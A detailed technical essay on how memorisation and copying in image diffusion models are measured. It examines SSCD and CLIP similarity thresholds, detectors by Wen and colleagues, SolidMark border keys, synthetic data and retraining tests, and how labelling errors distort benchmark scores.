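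De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic do report how well CLIP similarity agrees with human judgement. They asked three raters to judge each of 1,000 pairs, each a famous image and a picture that a model had generated from its title. The first question was whether the generated picture evoked the original. Counting a CLIP similarity above 0.7 as a yes matched the majority answer 91% of the time. Always answering yes would have matched it about 79% of the time, because the published precision and recall imply that the majority said yes for that share of the pairs. The raters' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

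For the second question, raters used a five-point scale to score how much specific visual content the picture reused. The patch score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.84 for pairs with high patch scores and 0.68 for those with low scores, but only 0.35 for those in the middle, where most partial copies fall. The study didn't compare SSCD with the raters, so these figures can't support any SSCD threshold.

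De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also tested PDF-Embedding, a network that predicts how strongly one picture replicates another on a scale from 0 to 5. On composites with half the area copied, its predictions ranged from 0 to 4. Among pictures that models generated from the titles of still images, those in its top grade had patch scores from 0.04 to 0.93. The two measures disagree partly because they define replication differently. Stable Diffusion 3's versions of *Napoleon Crossing the Alps* keep the famous arrangement of horse and rider but change the perspective and details, so PDF-Embedding grades them as strong replicas while the patch score indicates almost no reuse. Testers who grade copies should record the extent of a copy and its closeness separately, because one number can't represent both.

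### Checks for each kind of error

To find missed copies, a tester has to look below the threshold. For each generated image, or for a random sample, the tester can keep the 20 or so nearest training images regardless of score and compare them with it patch by patch. Subtracting one image from the other also helps when they line up. For a template copy, the difference image is dark except in the region that varies, while two merely similar pictures differ all over. The tester can also check without training data by generating more images from the same prompt and looking for regions that stay fixed while the rest changes, as copied regions tend to do.

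To find false alarms, one can compare each match with the matched training image's nearest neighbours in the training set. If a generated curtain has a similarity of 0.57 to a training curtain, and that training curtain has a similarity of 0.57 to another, the match is not unusual. If a generated cart has a similarity of 0.55 to a training cart whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of only 0.23, the match is worth inspecting. The generated image should be closer to the training image than its neighbours are by a clear margin. The AuthPct rule flags images that are even slightly closer, and about half of new images can fail it. One can set the margin using unseen real images of the same subject. Duplicates need to be removed from the training set first, as for the ratio test.

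The remaining pairs need human inspection. At least three people should judge each pair without seeing its score, and the set should include controls that pair real images the model wasn't trained on with their nearest training images. It helps to ask separately how much of the picture matches, how closely it matches, and whether most pictures of the subject would contain the matching part. Raters can answer the last question only if they also see several other training images of the same subject. For example, someone who doesn't know how little theatre curtains vary could mistake two separate pictures of them for a copy.

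## Encoder scores as the answer key for other detectors

Comparing generated images with training images requires access to the training data and, for a large model, a search through millions of images. Some researchers instead look for signs of memorisation inside the model while it generates. Their detectors need no search, and some can flag memorisation before the image is finished. To measure a detector's accuracy, however, researchers need examples already labelled as copied or new, and they usually get the labels from SSCD.

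### How strongly a prompt steers the image

A memorised prompt leads to nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise. Wen and colleagues concluded that such a prompt steers the process unusually strongly, and they built a detector that measures this. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The detector's score is the average size of that difference over $T$ steps:

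$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\epsilon(x_t,p)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $p$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. If the predictions for two pixels are $(0.5, 0.6)$ with the prompt and $(0.2, 0.2)$ without it, the difference is $(0.3, 0.4)$, and the step contributes its length, 0.5. A high score suggests memorisation. One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, but the results make the correct direction clear. The model computes both predictions anyway, so the score adds almost no computation.

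*How Diffusion Models Memorize* offers an explanation. Each noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished image, and at any step the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt is proportional to the difference between their estimates. At the first step, the estimate without the prompt is close to the average of all training images. If the model has memorised the image that belongs to the prompt, the estimate with the prompt is already close to that image. The first-step score therefore reflects how far the memorised image is from the average. If this is right, a memorised image that resembles the average should be harder to detect.

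### Webster's 500 prompts as a benchmark

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on Webster's 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, all of which, they say, score above 0.7 under SSCD. They compared these with 2,000 ordinary prompts, drawn equally from LAION captions, COCO photo captions, user prompts on the website Lexica, and random strings. They assumed that the model had memorised none of the 2,000.

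The detector had an AUC of 0.960 using one image per prompt and only the first denoising step, which took 0.2 seconds. It found 76.0% of the memorised prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. With 32 images per prompt and the first ten steps, the AUC was 0.999 and the detector found 98.8%. Wen and colleagues also generated 16 images per prompt and measured how similar they were, which gave an AUC of 0.676 with pixel distances and 0.934 with SSCD features.

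A 1% limit allows only 20 false alarms among 2,000 prompts, so the assumption about ordinary prompts matters. If the 500 LAION captions produced matches at the 1.88% rate found in Somepalli and colleagues' search, about nine of them would produce an image with a similarity above 0.5. Almost half of the permitted false alarms could then be correct detections.

There is more doubt about the 500 memorised prompts. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* gives the labels that Webster released with the list. The model reproduced the prompt's own training image for 86 prompts and a different training image for 30, and it produced template copies for 229. Webster found no copy for the remaining 155.

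If Wen and colleagues used the same list, their detector flagged at least 149 of those 155 prompts, because it found 98.8% of the 500 and so missed only six. The prompts may lead to copies that Webster didn't find, or they may steer the model strongly for some other reason, such as a caption occurring so often in the training data that the model links it to a narrow range of pictures. Someone would have to inspect the images to find out. If the 155 prompts don't produce copies, a detector that was right about every prompt would find only 69% of the "memorised" ones, have an AUC of about 0.85, and look much worse than Wen and colleagues' detector.

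A detector's alarms can be nearly all correct under Webster's list and mostly false under stricter labels. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* counts a prompt as memorised only if it scores above 0.7 against its own training image, which makes 311 of the 446 available prompts normal. A detector that missed six prompts on the full list would have flagged at least 305 of those 311. These labels are surely too strict, since they miss copies of other training images. The gap between the two guesses was larger on average for the other 135 prompts than for the 311, so a higher alarm threshold would separate the two groups to some extent.

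### The same labels in later work

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* proposes a detector that doesn't need a prompt. It adds a little noise to a finished image, feeds the result to the model and measures the standard deviation of the features in one of the model's own layers. The method is based on a mathematical analysis of a small network, in which a memorised image strongly activates a few units while a new image activates many units moderately. The Stable Diffusion test uses Wen and colleagues' prompts, and the memorisation labels for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 come directly from SSCD.

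In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that Stable Diffusion's default sampler often produces visibly damaged pictures from memorised prompts. They traced the damage to unusually large changes between denoising steps. Their detector measures the typical size of these changes on 50 ordinary LAION captions and flags a new generation if its changes differ too much from that size. For the test, they counted all 500 of Webster's prompts as memorised.

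Jing and colleagues monitor a CIFAR-10 model at each of its 18 denoising steps. A small network, trained on examples that SSCD labelled, turns the measurements so far into a score. SSCD's errors can therefore affect both the detector and the test of its accuracy.

| Work | Images or prompts labelled memorised | Images or prompts labelled new | AUC | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Webster's 500 prompts | 2,000 ordinary prompts | 0.999 | 98.8% at 1% false alarms |
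| *Balanced Representation Space*, Stable Diffusion | 500 examples, following Wen and colleagues | 500 examples, following Wen and colleagues | 0.987 | 96.1% at 1% |
| *Balanced Representation Space*, ImageNet | SSCD above 0.9 | SSCD below 0.5 | 0.995 | 91.2% at 1% |
| *Balanced Representation Space*, CIFAR-10 | SSCD above 0.9 | SSCD below 0.5 | 0.998 | 98.4% at 1% |
| Huang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Webster's 500 prompts | 500 ordinary prompts | 0.9995 | 99.2% at 1% |
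| Jing and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | SSCD above 0.9 | SSCD below 0.5 | – | 99.4–99.8% at a 5% limit |

Huang and colleagues took their ordinary prompts from Lexica, COCO and GPT-4, whereas Webster's prompts are web captions from LAION, so a detector could gain some accuracy merely by responding to caption style. Calibrating on ordinary LAION captions reduces this risk, but including several hundred of them among the test prompts, as Wen and colleagues did, would be a better safeguard.

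Jing and colleagues generated 25,000 images, of which 2,881 had SSCD scores above 0.9 and 5,104 scored below 0.5. They left out the other 17,015, or 68%. The model's copying rate is 11.5% with a threshold of 0.9 and 79.6% with a threshold of 0.5, so the omitted images include almost every case on which researchers might disagree. The detector would also encounter such images in ordinary use. About 92% of the images it flagged would score above 0.9 if it flagged none of these middle cases, but only 14% would if it flagged all of them.

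The method has a mathematical guarantee that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. But the guarantee covers only images labelled as new, which are the fifth of the model's output with the lowest SSCD similarity to the training data. Jing and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to the images in between.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test contains 500 images labelled memorised and 500 labelled new, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. A perfect detector flags the 475 images correctly labelled memorised and the 25 memorised images wrongly labelled new. Scored against these labels, it appears to have an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.95.

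Labelling errors distort the usual measure, the share of memorised images found at a 1% false alarm rate, far more. This rate allows only five false alarms among the 500 images labelled new, but 25 of those images are really memorised. If the 25 are spread evenly through the perfect detector's ranking of memorised images, the threshold has to rise until only the top fifth of memorised images exceed it. The perfect detector then appears to find 19% of the memorised images, while a detector that reproduced all the labelling errors would appear to find 100%.

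The published detectors score far above 19%, so the labels used to score them can't contain many random errors of this kind. Either nearly all the labels are correct, or the detectors and the labels are wrong about the same images. There is some reason to believe the first, because Wen and colleagues' detector uses neither SSCD nor the training images, and two such different methods are unlikely to agree by accident. But they could share a cause of error. A prompt for a plain logo on a white background might steer the model strongly, and its images might also match a training image under SSCD because such logos look alike. Both methods would then indicate memorisation even if the model had copied nothing.

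A small difference in agreement with the labels also can't establish which of two detectors is more accurate. If a detector agrees with the labels 99% of the time, and the labels are right 95% of the time, the detector's true accuracy is between 94% and 96%. A rival that agrees with the labels 98% of the time could have a true accuracy of up to 97%, so it may be the better detector.

### Methods that claim to reduce copying

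Researchers who try to stop a model from copying usually measure success by how far SSCD similarity falls, so the encoder's errors affect their results too. Huang and colleagues report that their method reduced the memorisation rate, which they define as the share of images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5, to 0.0%. At that threshold, SSCD found only about one in five of the template copies in Di and colleagues' hand-labelled images, so a good deal of template copying could remain even at a rate of zero. Huang and colleagues warn that a low rate can be misleading because it may also mean that the pictures have nothing to do with the prompt, and they show examples for readers to inspect.

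*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. Attention heads are the parts of the network that link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. In each of the first four attention layers, the researchers identified the few heads that responded most strongly to the prompt and removed the part of their output that the prompt had caused. The average SSCD similarity on Webster's 500 prompts fell from 0.512 to 0.158. Doing the same in all 16 layers gave the lowest similarity, 0.069, but it was not the best setting because the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, dropped from 0.301 to 0.174.

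The starting average of 0.512 is also low for prompts that are supposed to produce copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* warns that a method can look better than it is when the prompts already produce little copying, and keeps only prompts that score above 0.7. With that filter, the starting averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were 0.875 for exact copies and 0.776 for template copies. The paper's method, GUARD, weakens the model's attention to the words that attract most of it and steers the image away from what the full prompt would produce. It lowered the average to 0.079 for exact copies but only to 0.517 for template copies, so a good number of images probably still exceeded the common threshold of 0.5.

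This filter makes the test harder, but it also removes the template copies that SSCD scores below 0.7, so the remaining prompts are those whose copying SSCD detects well. The researchers also used SSCD to choose settings for the main comparison. They tried several for each method and kept the one with the lowest SSCD similarity, provided that the CLIP score didn't fall too far.

Choosing in this way can favour changes that lower the SSCD score without removing the copied content. In Chen, Vice and colleagues' example, covering a tenth of a copied picture lowered its SSCD similarity to below 0.5. A method that placed an unrelated object in front of an otherwise copied scene might therefore appear to work. This could happen in practice, because Wen and colleagues observed that an earlier method, which inserts random words into the prompt, sometimes adds unwanted things to the picture and often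 fails to stop the copying.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by causing the memorisation themselves. To test ways of reducing copying, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 images repeated 200 times each, together with 120,000 other images. They knew which images the model had seen most often, so they didn't need SSCD to choose the prompts, though they still used it to measure the result.

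### Checking SSCD against DINO

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (March 2026) also compares its SSCD results with those from a second encoder, DINO. It measures the DINO similarity between each generated image and its nearest training image, then does the same for the five nearest, and reports that the conclusions agree with those from SSCD. GUARD reduced similarity under both encoders and had the strongest overall results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

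This is evidence against the worry that GUARD lowers SSCD similarity only through some quirk of that encoder. DINO was trained on a different task, so DINO similarity to the nearest training images would be unlikely to fall if the pictures had hardly changed. The check also covers template copies, for which the SSCD labels are least reliable.

The agreement between SSCD and DINO is limited evidence. SSCD had already selected the prompts, so DINO could not reveal copying on prompts that SSCD had excluded. Almost any strong intervention also moves a picture away from the original, which lowers both scores. Agreement is more informative when both encoders rank methods with similar results in the same order.

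A second encoder also adds less if it misses the same copies as the first. If each missed 20% of copies independently, both would miss only 4%, but if they missed the same 20%, the second would add nothing. Both encoders summarise a whole picture, so both are likely to miss small copied regions. People labelling a sample of the images that remain after treatment would find such copies, which a third encoder of the same kind might also miss.

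### Where the labels are safe

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that many of the examples are beyond dispute. When a generated picture matches a training image almost pixel for pixel, it will be classed as a copy whether the judgement is based on SSCD, pixel distance or human inspection. Encoder errors can't affect these labels much, so finding such cases is real evidence that a detector works.

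The reply is sound for exact copies, but these make up only part of the benchmark. In Webster's released labels, 116 of the 500 prompts (23%) reproduce a training image exactly, whether their own or another. Results for this group alone would be convincing, though less precise than the headline figures, because a detector that found all 116 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The high scores in the table don't show how the detectors would do on the disputed cases alone.

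On CIFAR-10, a score above 0.9 is weaker evidence of an exact copy, because the images are tiny and unlike those SSCD was trained on. However, the labels can be checked simply, because the training set of Jing and colleagues' model contained 100 images repeated 50 times each. If most of the 2,881 images labelled memorised had one of those 100 as their nearest neighbour, the labels would be hard to doubt, since the 100 make up 0.2% of the distinct images in the training set.

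## Checking a test against known answers

Researchers can't find SSCD's mistakes using labels that come from SSCD. They can get independent labels by controlling a model's training data. For example, they can attach a random mark to every training image and check whether the model reproduces it, or train a second model without the image in question.

### A random border as a key

SolidMark, the method of Kriplani and colleagues, uses random marks. It works as follows:

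1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each training image. This is the image's key. Surround the image with a grey border of that brightness, usually 16 pixels wide.
2. Train a model on the bordered images, or fine-tune an existing one.
3. Give the model a training image and its caption, with the border hidden, and have it fill in the border.
4. Average the brightness of the new border. The error is the absolute difference between this average and the key.
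5. Count the image as memorised if the error is within a tolerance, such as 0.1, 0.05 or 0.005.

If the key is 0.62 and the model's border averages 0.60, the error is 0.02, so the image counts as memorised at the first two tolerances but not at the third. The key is unrelated to the picture, so the model can't infer it from the content, although it could infer a missing piece of sky that way.

SolidMark measures retention. The model receives the training image itself, so a correct border doesn't show that anyone could obtain that image with a prompt.

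### How many matches are luck

A model that remembers nothing will still match some keys. A guess that isn't near either end of the scale has a 20% chance of being within 0.1 of a random key, and a guess that is itself random has a 19% chance. The published counts are close to these rates:

| Model | Within 0.1 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck | 19–20% | about 10% | 1.0% |
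| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on 5,000 web images | 21.7% | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| Model trained on CelebA faces | 18.5% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Model trained on STL-10 photographs | 18.8% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

Only the fine-tuned model scores above the rate expected by chance. If it reproduced some borders correctly from training and filled in the rest at random, it had memorised about 2% or 3% of its training images. Kriplani and colleagues present the CelebA result as evidence that SolidMark works on models without prompts, but those counts show no sign of memorisation.

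Luck also affects their comparison of the four prompt changes, which SolidMark ranks differently from SSCD similarity:

| Change to the prompt | Fall in 95th percentile of SSCD similarity | Fall in border matches within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words replaced or added | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Random numbers added | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| One word of the caption repeated | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Noise added to the text features | 3.6% | 5.8% |

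The method that ranks best under SSCD ranks worst under SolidMark, and the one that ranks worst under SSCD ranks second under SolidMark. But the percentages imply a starting count of about 549 matches, and about 490 to 500 of those would occur by chance. Removing all memorisation would therefore lower the count by only about 10%. The largest fall, 36 matches, is more than half of the excess over chance, but two independent runs would typically differ by about 30 anyway, so the experiment can't distinguish a useless method from one that removes most of the memorisation.

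Kriplani and colleagues attribute the small falls to the test's design. The four methods alter the prompt, but SolidMark still gives the model the picture. A changed prompt could stop a model from generating a copy without erasing anything it has stored, so the results don't contradict the fall in SSCD similarity.

They also tested whether the memory depends on exact pixels. Rotating the picture by one degree before asking for the border reduced the matches within 0.005 from 68 to 51, and a slight blur reduced them to 42. Chance alone would give about 50. This fits their claim that SolidMark detects pixel-level memory, but the evidence is only about 18 matches above chance.

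### SolidMark and repeated images

Copies of one photograph normally receive different borders, so the model has no single correct border to learn. Kriplani and colleagues repeated 50 images up to five times, with a new key for each copy, and made ten attempts per image. They counted an image as memorised if any attempt matched any of its keys. At the strictest tolerance, the share counted as memorised rose from 10% with two copies to 36% with five. This rise isn't evidence of memorisation, because five keys are easier to match by chance than two. Ten independent random guesses would give 18% and 40%.

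A second experiment gave all copies of an image the same border. Kriplani and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 200,000 web images, with ten images repeated 2,000 times each and another ten repeated 1,000 times each. The model got within 0.1 of the key for six of these 20 images, compared with about four expected by chance. These are the images it was most likely to memorise. Either the model hadn't stored them, or having it fill in the border didn't reveal that it had. Generating pictures from their captions would help show which. Until someone does this, a low SolidMark score is weak evidence that a model retains nothing.

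In a 2024 workshop version, Kriplani and colleagues proposed the score as a lower bound on pixel-level memorisation, but it can be one only after chance matches are subtracted. SolidMark also requires control over training, so it can't test a finished model whose training images had no borders.

The borders could still help validate an encoder. A tester would generate images from captions, crop off the borders, and use SSCD to find matches. A real copy of a photograph whose key is 0.62 should have a border near 0.62, while a look-alike's border should be right only by chance. If a share $t$ of the matches are real copies and the model copies borders along with pictures, the share with the right border, within 0.1, is about $t+0.2(1-t)$. A result of 60% would mean that half the matches are real. Repeating the test at several similarity thresholds would show where false matches become common.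 Kriplani and colleagues have released models trained with borders but haven't reported such a test.

### Data from a known formula

In their main experiments, Buchanan and colleagues draw $N$ training points from $K$ equally likely Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with variance $\sigma_\star^2$, instead of using photographs. Because they know this distribution, they can draw as many new points as they like and measure how well a model denoises them. A model that has learned the clusters does about as well on new points as on training points, while one that has only stored its training points does much worse on new ones.

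The model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of $M$ Gaussian clusters, not a neural network, and training adjusts the clusters' centres and shared variance. It can represent the true distribution when $M=K$, but when $M=N$ it can also put a cluster of zero width on every training point, in which case it only generates copies of the training data.

They suppose that a trained model copies when copying gives a lower training loss. To find out when that happens, they compare the true denoiser with one that stores $M$ of the $N$ training points. At a given noise level, let $\psi$ be the ratio of signal to noise. The two losses exceed that of a model storing all $N$ points by about

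$$\frac{d\sigma_\star^2}{\psi\sigma_\star^2+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\left(1-\frac MN\right)d\sigma_\star^2,$$

where $C$ is between 1 and 2. The first quantity doesn't depend on $M$, while the second shrinks as the model stores more points. They are equal when

$$\frac MN=1-\frac{1}{C(\psi\sigma_\star^2+1)}.$$

With $\sigma_\star^2=1$, $\psi=4$ and $C=1$, this fraction is 0.8. In a training set of 200 points, a model that stores more than 160 of them would have a lower loss than one that uses the true clusters. Training covers many noise levels, so the exact fraction depends on how much weight each level gets. If those weights are fixed, the fraction doesn't depend on $N$, so the critical model size should grow in proportion to the size of the training set.

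The trained models changed abruptly from generalising to copying, and at least half of their samples were copies once $M$ reached about $0.8N$. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights to fit the observed transitions in some settings, then predicted the transitions in others. The squared error in $M/N$ was below $2\times10^{-4}$, which corresponds to about 1.4% of $N$, or what they describe as one or two clusters on average. The theory correctly predicted that $M$ at the transition grows linearly with $N$, but the slope of 4/5 came from the data.

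The formula doesn't give a critical size for Stable Diffusion, because a neural network has no number $M$ of stored points to compare with $N$, and nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from. Buchanan and colleagues found a similar transition for their clothing shapes in random colours, but they tested the numerical prediction only on the simpler clusters. They left partly repeated data for future work.

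The clothing images would be a demanding test of an encoder-based measure of emission. A model that generalises produces familiar shapes in new colours, which are new images by construction. SSCD was trained to ignore colour changes, so it might classify nearly all of these images as copies. Buchanan and colleagues used the ratio test and didn't try an encoder. Running SSCD on images from one model known to generalise and another known to copy would show whether any threshold separates the two.

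### Drawing a given image out of a model

In *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) ask how readily a model produces a given image. If the model has strongly memorised the image, a wide range of starting noise should lead to it.

Their method searches for a Gaussian distribution of noise, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each entry $i$, from which the model reliably reproduces the image. The score is the distribution's KL divergence from ordinary standard noise:

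$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

A score of zero means that ordinary noise is enough, so lower scores indicate stronger memorisation. An entry with mean 1 and variance 0.25 adds about 0.82 to the score.

The search minimises the denoising error plus a weight times this divergence. When the error stops falling, the algorithm halves the weight; otherwise it raises the weight slightly. The search stops once the noise reproduces the image. For Stable Diffusion, the search also adjusts the prompt, so it can find a memorised image even if the original caption doesn't produce it.

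Ma and colleagues compared the score with several measures based on training loss. For a CIFAR-10 model, they looked for training images that appeared among a million generated ones. They found 99 and added 1,000 other training images for comparison.

| Measure | AUC | Share found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted noise | 0.981 | 41.4% |
| Error in the predicted image | 0.180 | 0% |
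| Change in likelihood when training omits the image | 0.418 | 0% |
| Inversion-based score | 0.997 | 89.9% |

The first two measures use the same predictions and differ only in how they weight the noise levels. Yet the memorised images usually had larger errors than the other images on the second measure. Ma and colleagues conclude that training loss is an unreliable sign of memorisation because its values aren't comparable between images. For example, a plain picture can be easy to denoise even if the model hasn't stored it.

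The conclusion is less clear for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the original captions, the error in the predicted noise perfectly separated 76 memorised images from 50 ordinary ones. The inversion-based score without captions identified 84.2% of the memorised images at the same false alarm limit, which allows no false alarms when there are only 50 ordinary images.

Ma and colleagues also used the score to study the causes of memorisation. Repeating images 5 to 20 times lowered their scores, as did longer training. The size of the training set made little difference when every model trained for the same number of epochs. They point out that earlier studies often trained for more epochs on small training sets, which may partly explain the heavier copying seen with those sets.

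The score is closer to measuring retention than emission, because it can reveal an image that ordinary prompts never produce. But some images the model never trained on, and so can't have memorised, got lower scores than images it did train on. The score therefore partly reflects how easy an image is to produce. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports a similar problem with a search that adjusts the text features. The search could make Stable Diffusion reproduce images it hadn't memorised, so success alone doesn't prove memorisation. However, it needed hundreds of steps for those images, compared with about ten for memorised ones.

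Ma and colleagues use the SSCD distance between the generated and target images to decide whether the search has succeeded, so their score can't independently validate SSCD. Someone could replace SSCD with a strict pixel distance and then check whether the lowest-scoring images are the same ones an SSCD search finds. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Removing an image's influence

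Another way to test whether a generated picture depends on a training image is to remove the image, retrain the model and generate the picture again. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes such an experiment on CIFAR-10, in which the researchers removed the training images that seemed most influential and restarted the retrained model from the same noise. They tested two similarity-based rankings in the same way. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) also treats retraining as the standard for judging a method that traces outputs to training data. But retraining a model separately for every training image soon requires too much computation.

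Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoid most of this computation by combining many small models, or components, into one. Each training image gets a code of zeros and ones that determines which components train on it. With four components and two ones per code, there are six codes. An image with the code 1100 trains only components 1 and 2. Dropping these two removes its influence completely, while every image with a different code still contributes to component 3 or 4. Twenty components with ten ones per code allow 184,756 codes, enough to remove any one of 162,770 images while keeping the others.

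Dai and Gifford use a combined model that averages its components' predictions. They generate a picture, then remove each training image in turn, generating the picture again from the same noise each time. The largest change caused by any one removal is the picture's counterfactual radius. A small radius means the picture doesn't depend on any single training image. They can also remove all the images of one person, or by one artist, together.

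They trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, whether they measured change by pixel distance or with OpenCLIP, a version of the CLIP encoder. A power law fitted the pixel results better ($R^2=0.85$) than the OpenCLIP results ($R^2=0.59$). The trend also held for people and artists. In an experiment with purely black and white digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever training image they removed.

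*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out that dropping components leaves a smaller combined model than retraining would. The smaller size alone could change a picture. But Dai and Gifford also retrained 1,280 ordinary models from scratch, each without one digit image. The radius was again smaller with 1,024 training images than with 256, so the trend isn't merely a result of dropping components.

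### When the nearest image isn't the cause

Dai and Gifford also tested whether a picture's nearest training image had influenced it. They removed that image, or its whole unit, and generated the picture again. If the same training image was still the nearest, although the new model had never seen it, the original attribution was wrong. Let $p_1$ be the share of pictures for which this happens, and $p_2$ the share whose nearest image stays the same after removing an unrelated unit. The false attribution rate is

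$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

If the nearest image stays the same in 30% of cases after it is removed and in 60% ($p_2$) after an unrelated image is removed, the rate is 50%. Dividing by $p_2$ accounts for changes that have nothing to do with the removed image.

The rate rose with training set size for pixel distance, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and LPIPS, another measure based on a neural network. For example, a model trained on 50,000 artworks made a landscape whose nearest training image by pixel distance was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training set left the landscape largely unchanged.

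Every generated picture has a nearest training image, and Dai and Gifford applied no threshold, so most of the pairs may not have looked like copies. Their result therefore doesn't show that copy detectors are usually wrong. They also didn't test SSCD. To validate it, someone could calculate the false attribution rate only for pairs that score above 0.5, then above 0.6, and so on. A rate that stayed high at strict thresholds would be a serious problem for SSCD.

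Causal influence can also differ from copying. If the training set contains two identical photographs, removing one may change nothing, because the model can still learn the picture from the other. The match would then count as false even if the generated image were an exact copy. A tester should remove all duplicates together. The test could also miss rare copies, because Dai and Gifford measured the radius on only 25 to 100 pictures per model. They acknowledge that large models trained on plenty of data can still produce occasional near-identical copies.

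### Models that each lack the other's images

In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) used ordinary diffusion models instead of a combined one. They trained two models, A and B, on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added further images from four sources. From each source, 36 images went only to A, another 36 only to B, and 100 to neither. Each added image appeared between 1 and 32 times in its model's training set.

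In 100,000 samples from each model, the unusual images added to the training data appeared only if they had been included about eight times or more. López Amado and colleagues also measured retention by repeatedly applying the denoiser to an image at a fixed noise level. They recorded the highest noise level at which the image stayed recognisably close to the original, and set a threshold that 5% of images given to neither model would exceed. This measure flagged many added images that sampling never produced: 88.2% of coloured handwritten digits, 48.6% of house numbers, and 22.0% and 25.6% of images from two photograph collections.

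In another experiment, they repeated 64 images up to 800 times in the full CIFAR-10 training set. About a third of the generated images (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of these 64. A public model trained without the repetitions, used as a control, retained the same images much less strongly. A test of emission could use the generated copies as known positives if someone confirmed them without the encoder under test.

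### Has anyone validated SSCD this way?

Nobody appears to have used border keys, Buchanan and colleagues' synthetic data or the removal of training images to choose an SSCD threshold. Checks on altered copies of real images, such as those in *Memorization Detection Benchmark for Generative Image models*, are more common. The closest check on a diffusion model's own copies is in Majhi and Bagchi's *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026).

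Majhi and Bagchi used 61 training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces, according to the MemBench benchmark, which confirmed them by reverse image search. That search may itself rely on an encoder. For comparison, they generated 2,365 control images from captions whose training images they believed the model hadn't memorised. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the test found 39 of the 61 memorised images (64%) and flagged only one of the control images (0.04%).

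The two percentages aren't directly comparable because half of the memorised images had at least 21 attempts to pass the threshold, while each control caption had one. With 21 independent attempts, about 0.9% of control captions would pass.

Majhi and Bagchi therefore gave both groups 12 attempts and compared each memorised image's best score with the best scores of the controls. Their procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected images to 5%. It found about 46 of the 61, so the same encoder could detect some of the copies missed at 0.5. With the median score instead of the best, it found about 35, because the model reproduces some images only occasionally.

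The controls must go through the same steps as the images under test. In one version of their test, Majhi and Bagchi checked whether a generated image was more similar to its caption's training image than to random training images. This version wrongly labelled 596 of the 2,365 controls as memorised, because images that match the same caption resemble each other.

These error rates apply to comparisons with one known training image, not to a search through millions, where chance matches are far more common. Majhi and Bagchi also planted copies in the output of a CIFAR-10 model that didn't copy. With ten slightly noisy training images among 500 samples, counting very close pixel matches detected the copying in all five trials. A test that checked only whether the nearest real image was a training image needed 50 copies. They didn't run SSCD on these copies.

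López Amado and colleagues' pair of models would allow a more direct check, without anyone having to label pairs by eye. Model A can't have memorised an image that only B saw, so any match between A's output and such an image is false. If the images that only one model saw were assigned at random, A's output should have about as many false matches to images only A saw. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.6, A's samples include 500 matches to images only A saw and 20 to images only B saw. Then about 480 of the 500 are real, or 96%. If the counts at a threshold of 0.4 are 900 and 300, there are at least 600 real copies, and the stricter threshold finds at most 80% of them.
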